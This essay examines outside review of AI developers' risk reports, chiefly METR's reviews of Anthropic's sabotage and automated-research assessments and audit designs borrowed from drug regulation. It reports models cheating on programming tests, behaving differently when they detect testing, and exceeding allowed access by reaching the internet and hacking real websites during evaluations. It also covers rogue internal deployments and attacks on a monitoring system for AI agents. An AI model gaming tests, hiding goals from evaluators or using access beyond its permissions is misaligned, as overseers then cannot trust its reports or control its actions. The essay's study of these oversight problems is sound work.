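A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal pace, or the company expects them to, as long as AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

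Anthropic had narrowed this definition in July. The company would no longer count the threshold as met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Four months later, it declared that it had met the narrower version. This is evidence against the reasonable suspicion that it rewrote the threshold as it got close just to avoid meeting it.

The declaration supports Karnofsky's view that people admit more when less depends on it, but it isn't strong evidence, because nobody can know what Anthropic would have concluded under the old policy. Anthropic was also under outside pressure. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. The finding appeared in a prospectus, where leaving out an important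 risk can expose a company to lawsuits from investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have disclosed the finding as much from fear of misleading investors as because of the new policy.

It is also unclear what the finding requires. Anthropic based it on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, so the requirement may not apply yet if the company has met the threshold but no single model has. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

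Three weeks later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. This shows that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. But outsiders can't tell how much the threshold finding influenced the decision, and managers are free to end a voluntary pause.

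Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps. He wants laws that require risk assessments and audits, and that set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If such limits applied to every leading developer, a company that obeyed them wouldn't have to fall behind its competitors. But a developer close to the limit would again have a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't reached it.

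## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' risk reports?

Outside reviewers have usually agreed with the developer that the risk was low, but have often found that the developer's report didn't establish it. The fullest record comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's reports, describing what Anthropic let it see, what it objected to and what Anthropic changed. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, let alone the drafts, so these reviews offer an unusual chance to compare an analysis before and after outside criticism.

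METR breaks each report into its main claims. It grades the information and reasoning behind each claim, then states whether it agrees. It also rates individual problems as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem makes a claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't change METR's view of the report's main conclusion. A critical problem makes METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical problems in any of the three reports, though in May this was partly because of how it defines "critical".

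### October 2025: a second look at one answer

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report that Bowman's team spent about six months writing. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Anthropic (2025) finished its main draft on August 20, then revised it in response to comments from METR and an internal team.

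METR saw the unredacted report, sample data from earlier tests and a draft of the internal team's critique. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text is less reliable if training has put pressure on what the model writes. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The staff who answered the checklist seem not to have looked closely enough until METR asked a second time, though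 there is no sign that anyone lied.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic probably resolved more problems than the difference suggests, because some of those in the final version were new. METR still thought a model might act on a harmful goal without revealing it in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic was too confident its tests would detect this. It also wanted Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence were critical, so readers would know what result would have changed the conclusion. A year later, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold.

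METR could verify only part of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers to check for misrepresentation, but it had done only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models.

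### March 2026: agreement with two major objections

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a draft on February 11, asked about more than two dozen points and sent its criticisms two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. One of the significant ones was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated what a model would need to be able to do to commit sabotage. METR preferred a statement that a test could disprove.

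METR agreed again that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first major objection concerned Anthropic's tests for harmful goals. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic hadn't examined how this affected their behaviour. In its own programming tests, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked the two in the same way. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests.

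The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a small survey of its own staff, which METR didn't expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

Private answers only sometimes reassured METR. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological flaws and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. That made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also led METR to suspect that other experiments had undetected flaws. Anthropic also told METR that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had looked over those tasks manually. Anthropic could have withheld both facts if it had only wanted a favourable review.

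### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used the same survey as its main evidence for a different conclusion. It argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research.

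Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions Anthropic asked them, which Anthropic shared privately with METR. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and to the software that lets it work on long tasks. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

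If all 16 employees chose that answer, they might each think there is a 1% chance that the model could do the job, or each think there is a 49% chance. The survey results would be identical, but only the first belief would support the conclusion that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The sample was also small. Even if the question had been perfect and Anthropic had picked the employees at random from a large staff, 16 negative answers wouldn't show that nearly everyone agreed. If 17% of the staff thought the model could do the job, a sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. METR also doubted that employees could judge the model's ability accurately, because it had found in its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity that reliable answers to such questions are hard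 to get. If employees tend to make the same mistake, a larger sample won't correct it.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic named the threshold in the title and told employees in the first line that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that threshold. The label on the table with the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR didn't object to Anthropic explaining the survey's purpose, but thought the title, opening line and label could all encourage answers that made the model look less capable. It considered this a minor problem. Tetlock's experiments suggest why such wording could affect answers, since people who know their audience's views often shift towards them.

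### Why rechecking only the unwelcome answers lowers the count

Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three thought the model would probably be able to do the job within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic messaged the five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

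Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Asking people what they meant makes sense, because anyone can misread a question. But asking only those people can bias a survey even if everyone is honest and nobody feels any pressure, as an invented example shows.

Suppose four of 16 employees think a model meets a threshold and 12 think it doesn't. A quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer.

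| What the employee truly thinks | Answers yes | Answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model meets the threshold | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The model doesn't meet it | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Six people say yes and ten say no, but three of the six and one of the ten misread the question. If the company rechecks only the six, it counts three yes answers and misses the person who should have said yes. If it rechecks everyone, it finds the correct number, four.

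Rechecking only the yes answers can lower the count but never raise it. Nobody knows how much this mattered in the real survey, because Anthropic didn't report going back to the other 11 employees. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

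One of the five people never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant problem in its original review, because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one never gave a direct answer.

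METR also missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It discovered the error only when it reviewed the survey in more detail. One round of external review, with more than two dozen questions, had repeated the developer's mistake.

### The right conclusion from inadequate evidence

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely. For example, models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose what to investigate. Anthropic also hadn't explained why AI research would be automated earlier than dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted an explicit argument with evidence.

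METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that mattered, and after months of public use, there were no credible reports that it had. Private information from Anthropic also supported the conclusion, but METR still needed the outside evidence. Based only on Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

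Months of public use are reasonable evidence about a model's abilities. Many people would have liked a model that could do a researcher's job, so someone would probably have noticed if Opus 4.6 could. Public use is much weaker evidence about rare or hidden flaws, just as engineers learned little about the Nimrod's fire risk from 30 years of flying. It also starts only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model. METR finished its review on April 27, nearly two months after Anthropic had sent it the private material. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

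METR's grading system makes its criticism look milder than it was. METR didn't grade any flaw in Anthropic's argument as critical because it already had outside evidence for the conclusion. METR says that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some problems as critical if Anthropic couldn't supply enough. A reader who sees only the "Agree" next to the main conclusion in the summary table could easily miss that METR thought Anthropic had failed to prove it.

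### What Anthropic changed, and what it could have blocked

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| Significant problems | Fell from 6 to 3 | 2 removed, 6 left | 1 removed, 4 left |
| Minor problems | Fell from 17 to 9 | 6 removed, 9 left | 1 removed, 3 left |
| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of outside evidence |
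| Anthropic's control over publication | Review for confidential information | Redaction and veto | Redaction and veto |

The reviews show that outside readers can improve an analysis. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure and clarified several arguments. METR removed two problems from its May review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text about the survey. This is more direct evidence than practitioners' opinions of safety cases, because METR could see what changed between drafts.

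But most of these improvements came after METR had asked questions, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic's staff worked more carefully beforehand because they expected METR to read the report. In the May case, the staff probably knew that outsiders would read their conclusion, and they still based it on a survey that couldn't distinguish 1% from 49%. Anthropic also kept its main conclusion in all three cases, but METR agreed with those conclusions, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic responds when a reviewer tells it that its main conclusion is wrong.

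Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, which makes the record harder to interpret. METR says the veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic didn't use the veto. The only redaction in the three reviews was a sentence that METR reworded in March to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models. In March and May, Anthropic also let METR announce that a review was under way, so the public might have noticed if one never appeared. But METR's staff knew about the veto while they were writing. The published reviews are critical enough to suggest that it didn't silence them, though readers can't know whether the reviews would have been harsher without it.

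### When METR wrote the assessment itself

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's own argument, whereas the three reviews responded to Anthropic's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

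METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026, the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one that was very hard to stop. It expected this limit to weaken substantially in the following months.

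Anthropic's sabotage report from the same period sounds more reassuring than METR's, but the two don't contradict each other. Anthropic was estimating the risk of a catastrophe, which wouldn't include a small rogue deployment that staff quickly shut down. But readers learn more from METR's question about how close the danger is. If they know only that the risk is very low, they can't tell whether several safeguards would have to fail or whether the main protection is that the models aren't yet capable enough.

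METR had more freedom here than in its reviews. The companies could decide which of their private information METR published, but they had no right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

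METR acknowledges how much it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Karnofsky hopes such comparisons will pressure developers with weak risk reports, so METR's tact may have removed one benefit of studying four companies at once.

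Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and it is not meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for financial auditors.

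These ties are a weakness, but they work differently from the payments that biased Gujarat's auditors. METR's agreement to assess AI research abilities in Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, was unpaid. METR depends on the companies for access rather than fees, and may worry about losing it. The May review is evidence against outright capture, since METR publicly reported that Anthropic had miscounted its survey, but it doesn't show that METR would be as blunt about a finding that could stop a profitable release.

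### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next general risk report on August 14. In it, Anthropic raised two of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low", but neither change came from an outside review of its arguments.

The first was the rating for misaligned models, which act on goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic raised this rating after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" to reflect its uncertainty.

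Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the higher rating but finds several steps in the argument weak, including the assumption that staff would notice if models started to behave dangerously. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and three real websites were hacked. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, after similar events at OpenAI. The objection is serious because Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it causes a catastrophe.

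The second change corrected the February report itself. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the February report.

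Anthropic then used another model to search the contractors' messages, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

The Next Web notes that one safety report rarely corrects another. Anthropic's correction is good evidence of candour, because the company revealed an embarrassing failure that outsiders were unlikely to find. It also shows how narrow an external review can be. METR had reviewed the February report's section on automated research and had clearly stated that it hadn't reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a reviewer who had read those sections might have missed the problem, because Anthropic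 hadn't mentioned the platforms.

Anthropic had meanwhile reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers models that could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic said in August that its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold, which leaves open whether they would have met the old one. Mowshowitz thinks the replacement of experts is a sensible main scenario, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

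Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model described the section as largely faithful to the record but criticised one part as more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also noted that some test material had leaked into training data, and that Anthropic had redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them. This was not an outside review, because the model is Anthropic's own, but a more independent reviewer with similar access could have found the same problems.

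The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports, but it didn't request one. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, so they had less information than the model did. Anthropic could veto their review but made no redactions. The review appeared on October 20, more than three months after the period the report covered.

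### More access, and more redactions

METR had much better access for its review of the August section on automated research. It read the private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, although it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold for AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and shows that the company was less certain than it sounded in public. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from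 the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but readers couldn't tell how close that figure was to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic had done the analysis but left its doubts out of the public version. The February survey, by contrast, gave employees no chance to state the probabilities that Anthropic's conclusion depended on. Publishing more of the survey would have shown readers that those probabilities were missing, but it wouldn't have supplied them.

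The public may also overestimate how independent an outside test is. In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. According to METR (2026), that work relied mainly on what METR knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. When a reviewer relies on the developer's data, its agreement is some evidence that the developer interpreted the data reasonably, but little evidence that the data are right.

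Access widened again in the autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, and would let its employees share confidential information with the investigators, initially for eight weeks.

The first big result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be from about 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up.

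METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Because of the redactions, outside experts can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

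## Which arrangements make writing for an auditor improve the analysis?

Writing for an auditor is most likely to improve an analysis when the writers commit, before testing, to what would count as dangerous, and the auditor can check the raw results. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Arguing the opposite case or placing auditors inside the company could catch problems that a fixed plan would miss, but researchers have tested these approaches much less.

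### Deciding in advance what would count as danger

An analyst who already knows a model's score can usually find a reason why it isn't alarming. To prevent this, the developer can write a plan before anyone runs the tests, listing every test, how hard the testers will try to bring out the model's abilities, and which result would count as dangerous. The auditor keeps a copy and later receives all the results, including logs of individual attempts, so the auditor can easily notice a missing test or a changed threshold.

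The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, works in a similar way. A company that wants approval for a drug must register its trials with the FDA beforehand and state how it will analyse them. It later submits the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians repeat the analysis. The same trials may also appear in medical journals, whose reviewers usually see only the finished article.

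*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews with the journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the result look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug worked | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

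A doctor who relied on journals would have found 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) seemed to show that the drug tested worked. The FDA thought only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) showed this. On average, the articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

The 11 misleading articles are the closest parallel to a slanted risk report. They emphasised a favourable result instead of the planned main result. Journal readers couldn't see the switch, but the FDA could because it had the original plan.

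Turner and colleagues used reviews by the FDA's own staff, so their study shows that a reader with the plan and the data could reach conclusions that other readers couldn't. It isn't evidence that drug companies wrote more honestly for the FDA. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, a power that few AI auditors have.

There is some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of treatments for cardiovascular disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome publicly. Registration may not explain the whole difference, because ordinary care had also improved, making it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

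A plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for 67 new trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors and developers register their tests in advance. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, because otherwise a developer could register a very lenient threshold. An auditor who had seen the thresholds for OpenAI's biology tests in advance could have asked where they came from before the company had a result to defend. The accountability experiments suggest that expecting a critical reader helps most at that stage.

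The method is harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A drug company can't quickly and secretly repeat a large trial, but staff at an AI developer test models throughout training and may know roughly how a model will score before they write the plan. The auditor would therefore need a record of every test, including informal ones. A plan covers only the dangers someone has thought of, so Brundage and colleagues want testers to keep attacking models in loosely structured ways as well.

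Besides risking a leak of information about weapons, sharing raw data could let a developer train its next model on an auditor's private questions. To detect this, auditors can hide distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a model has learned it.

### Arguing the opposite

A fixed plan stops analysts from moving a threshold, but they can still choose a test that a dangerous model would pass. To prevent that, someone has to look for reasons the argument could be wrong.

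In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose making this search part of the safety case. For each claim, writers record "defeaters", specific reasons the claim could be false even though its evidence is true. For each defeater, they must show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. The aim is an argument so thoroughly challenged that no credible new information would change the decision.

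A simple example for an AI model might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't break into a well-defended company network without human help |
| Evidence | It failed in all 20 attempts on a practice network |
| Defeater | Testers stopped each attempt after two hours, while the model was still making progress |
| Test | Make 20 new attempts of up to 40 hours each. One success refutes the claim |

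The evidence in the example is true but weaker than it looks. Suppose the analysts start with a 50% estimate that the model can break in. A model without this ability would fail every time. If a model with the ability would still fail all 20 short attempts 90% of the time, those failures lower the estimate only to about 47%. If such a model would fail all 20 longer attempts only 10% of the time, failing those too would lower the estimate to about 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby want analysts to make this kind of comparison by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

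A counter-case goes further and argues for the opposite conclusion. In this example, a colleague would write the strongest case that the model can break into the network. The colleague might point out that the model has completed every step of an intrusion separately, or that outsiders got further with better tools. Managers would read both documents. If both authors can use the same evidence equally well, that evidence probably doesn't support either conclusion.

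Psychologists have found some support for this approach. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave mixed evidence about the death penalty to students with strong views on it. Students told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the evidence for their own side. The bias disappeared among students told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. An AI safety analyst could ask the same question about a reassuring test. But these students had no product to release, and Bloomfield and Rushby base their method on engineering experience rather than a controlled comparison.

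Defeaters can also become a formality. Writers may list doubts they can easily answer, and a colleague assigned to argue the counter-case may not try very hard. An auditor can make this less likely by adding their own defeaters and rejecting weak answers.

The larger danger is that nobody thinks of the right hazard. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have all come from inadequate safety requirements, and none from a failure to check the software against them. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the flight-control software. Sensor failure would have been an easy defeater (a reason the safety argument might be wrong) to write down.

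They think AI developers are making a similar mistake by testing models without first working out how the whole system could cause harm, including the people who use a model and the infrastructure that delivers it. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters could have passed every test without protecting the contractor platforms where nobody had switched them on.

### What can an auditor see beyond the document?

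An outsider who has only the document can look for flaws in its argument but can't tell what its writers left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much an auditor can find out independently.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, testing one system, with some private information | Abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and staff who don't follow the policies | $300,000–$600,000 |
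| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Careless work and selective reporting of tests | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years, with access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
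| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 would probably improve a developer's analysis the most. At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company's own account of how it operates. At level 2, they repeat a sample of its tests and ask staff how managers really made decisions. Analysts who know this have a stronger reason to report unfavourable results, because an auditor might find them anyway.

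Even accurate tests can give a misleading picture if auditors examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The company runs many models and shows the auditor its best-behaved one.
- It changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could steal the model from a poorly protected server.

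They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

In January 2026, they estimated that level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and level 3 perhaps in early 2027, if developers and others invested enough. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if it succeeds. Nobody has tested the levels as a whole. The best evidence that direct checks work comes from outside AI, including the repeat measurements in Gujarat and California's workplace inspections.

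### Assessors inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its competitors did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar commitment.

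An embedded assessor can observe things that even an honest report might not describe. If a developer writes that a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour by its AI agents, an assessor in the office can try to get past the monitor, see whether anyone reads the alerts and ask staff what they do with them. The assessor may also hear about problems that managers have dismissed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity, with little effect, months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face during a test.

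There have been two small trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

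The trial at Anthropic is good evidence that an outsider with access can find real weaknesses, but weaker evidence about how staff write. An assessor who attends planning meetings could point out a missing threat months before the report is finished, but neither trial lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information, but the assessors would decide what else to publish and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. These terms would give assessors more independence than METR had in its early reviews, over which Anthropic had a veto. If managers ignored a serious problem, the assessors could take it to the board.

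Critics think daily contact could make assessors less willing to criticise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks start to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The contact that gives auditors better information may therefore make them less independent. Companies could rotate assessors to limit this, but each new one would have to learn the systems again.

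Amodei points out that banks already work alongside embedded supervisors. Gyges calls this comparison misleading because METR lacks a bank regulator's authority. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to eventually be able to report serious unresolved problems to the government, which would partly answer Gyges's objection.

The models may also behave differently around assessors. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the models appeared to be working for. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an assessor using an employee's account might see a slightly more cautious model than the public does.

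### Can a company audit itself?

A company can get some of the same benefits from its own auditors. Internal auditors check how well an organisation controls its risks, and report to the board instead of the managers whose work they examine. Large banks and listed companies have used them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI developers could use them too.

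Internal auditors could see sensitive records that a company wouldn't show outsiders, and could follow a decision from the first worrying test to the release. They could examine the models, the security systems around them, or how managers make decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to be the most expensive and to go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay useful for longer, because a company rarely changes who can stop a release. Decision-making is also where Stelling and colleagues found a large gap between typical safety frameworks and the best existing practice.

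The timing of audits also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. Internal auditors already work at the developer and can review a decision within days.

Internal auditors' weakness is that they depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Gomez and colleagues note that independence may be especially hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. They suggest that a senior internal auditor could lead the work and bring in outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public on its own.

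But reassuring the public isn't the main purpose of internal audit. A report that only the board will read gives its writers less reason to make the company look good, so it may be more candid than a published one, but also easier for the board to ignore. Gomez and colleagues analyse possible designs and don't measure results, so there is no direct evidence that internal audit has improved an AI developer's risk assessment.

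| Reviewer | What the reviewer can learn that a document can't show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor at level 2 | Whether tests give the same results when someone else runs them | Sees only samples, for a limited time |
| Embedded assessor | Whether safeguards work on live systems, and what staff think of them | May become friendly with staff or lose access |
| Internal auditor | How managers handled warnings over months or years | Depends on the company for a job |

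### The White House accord

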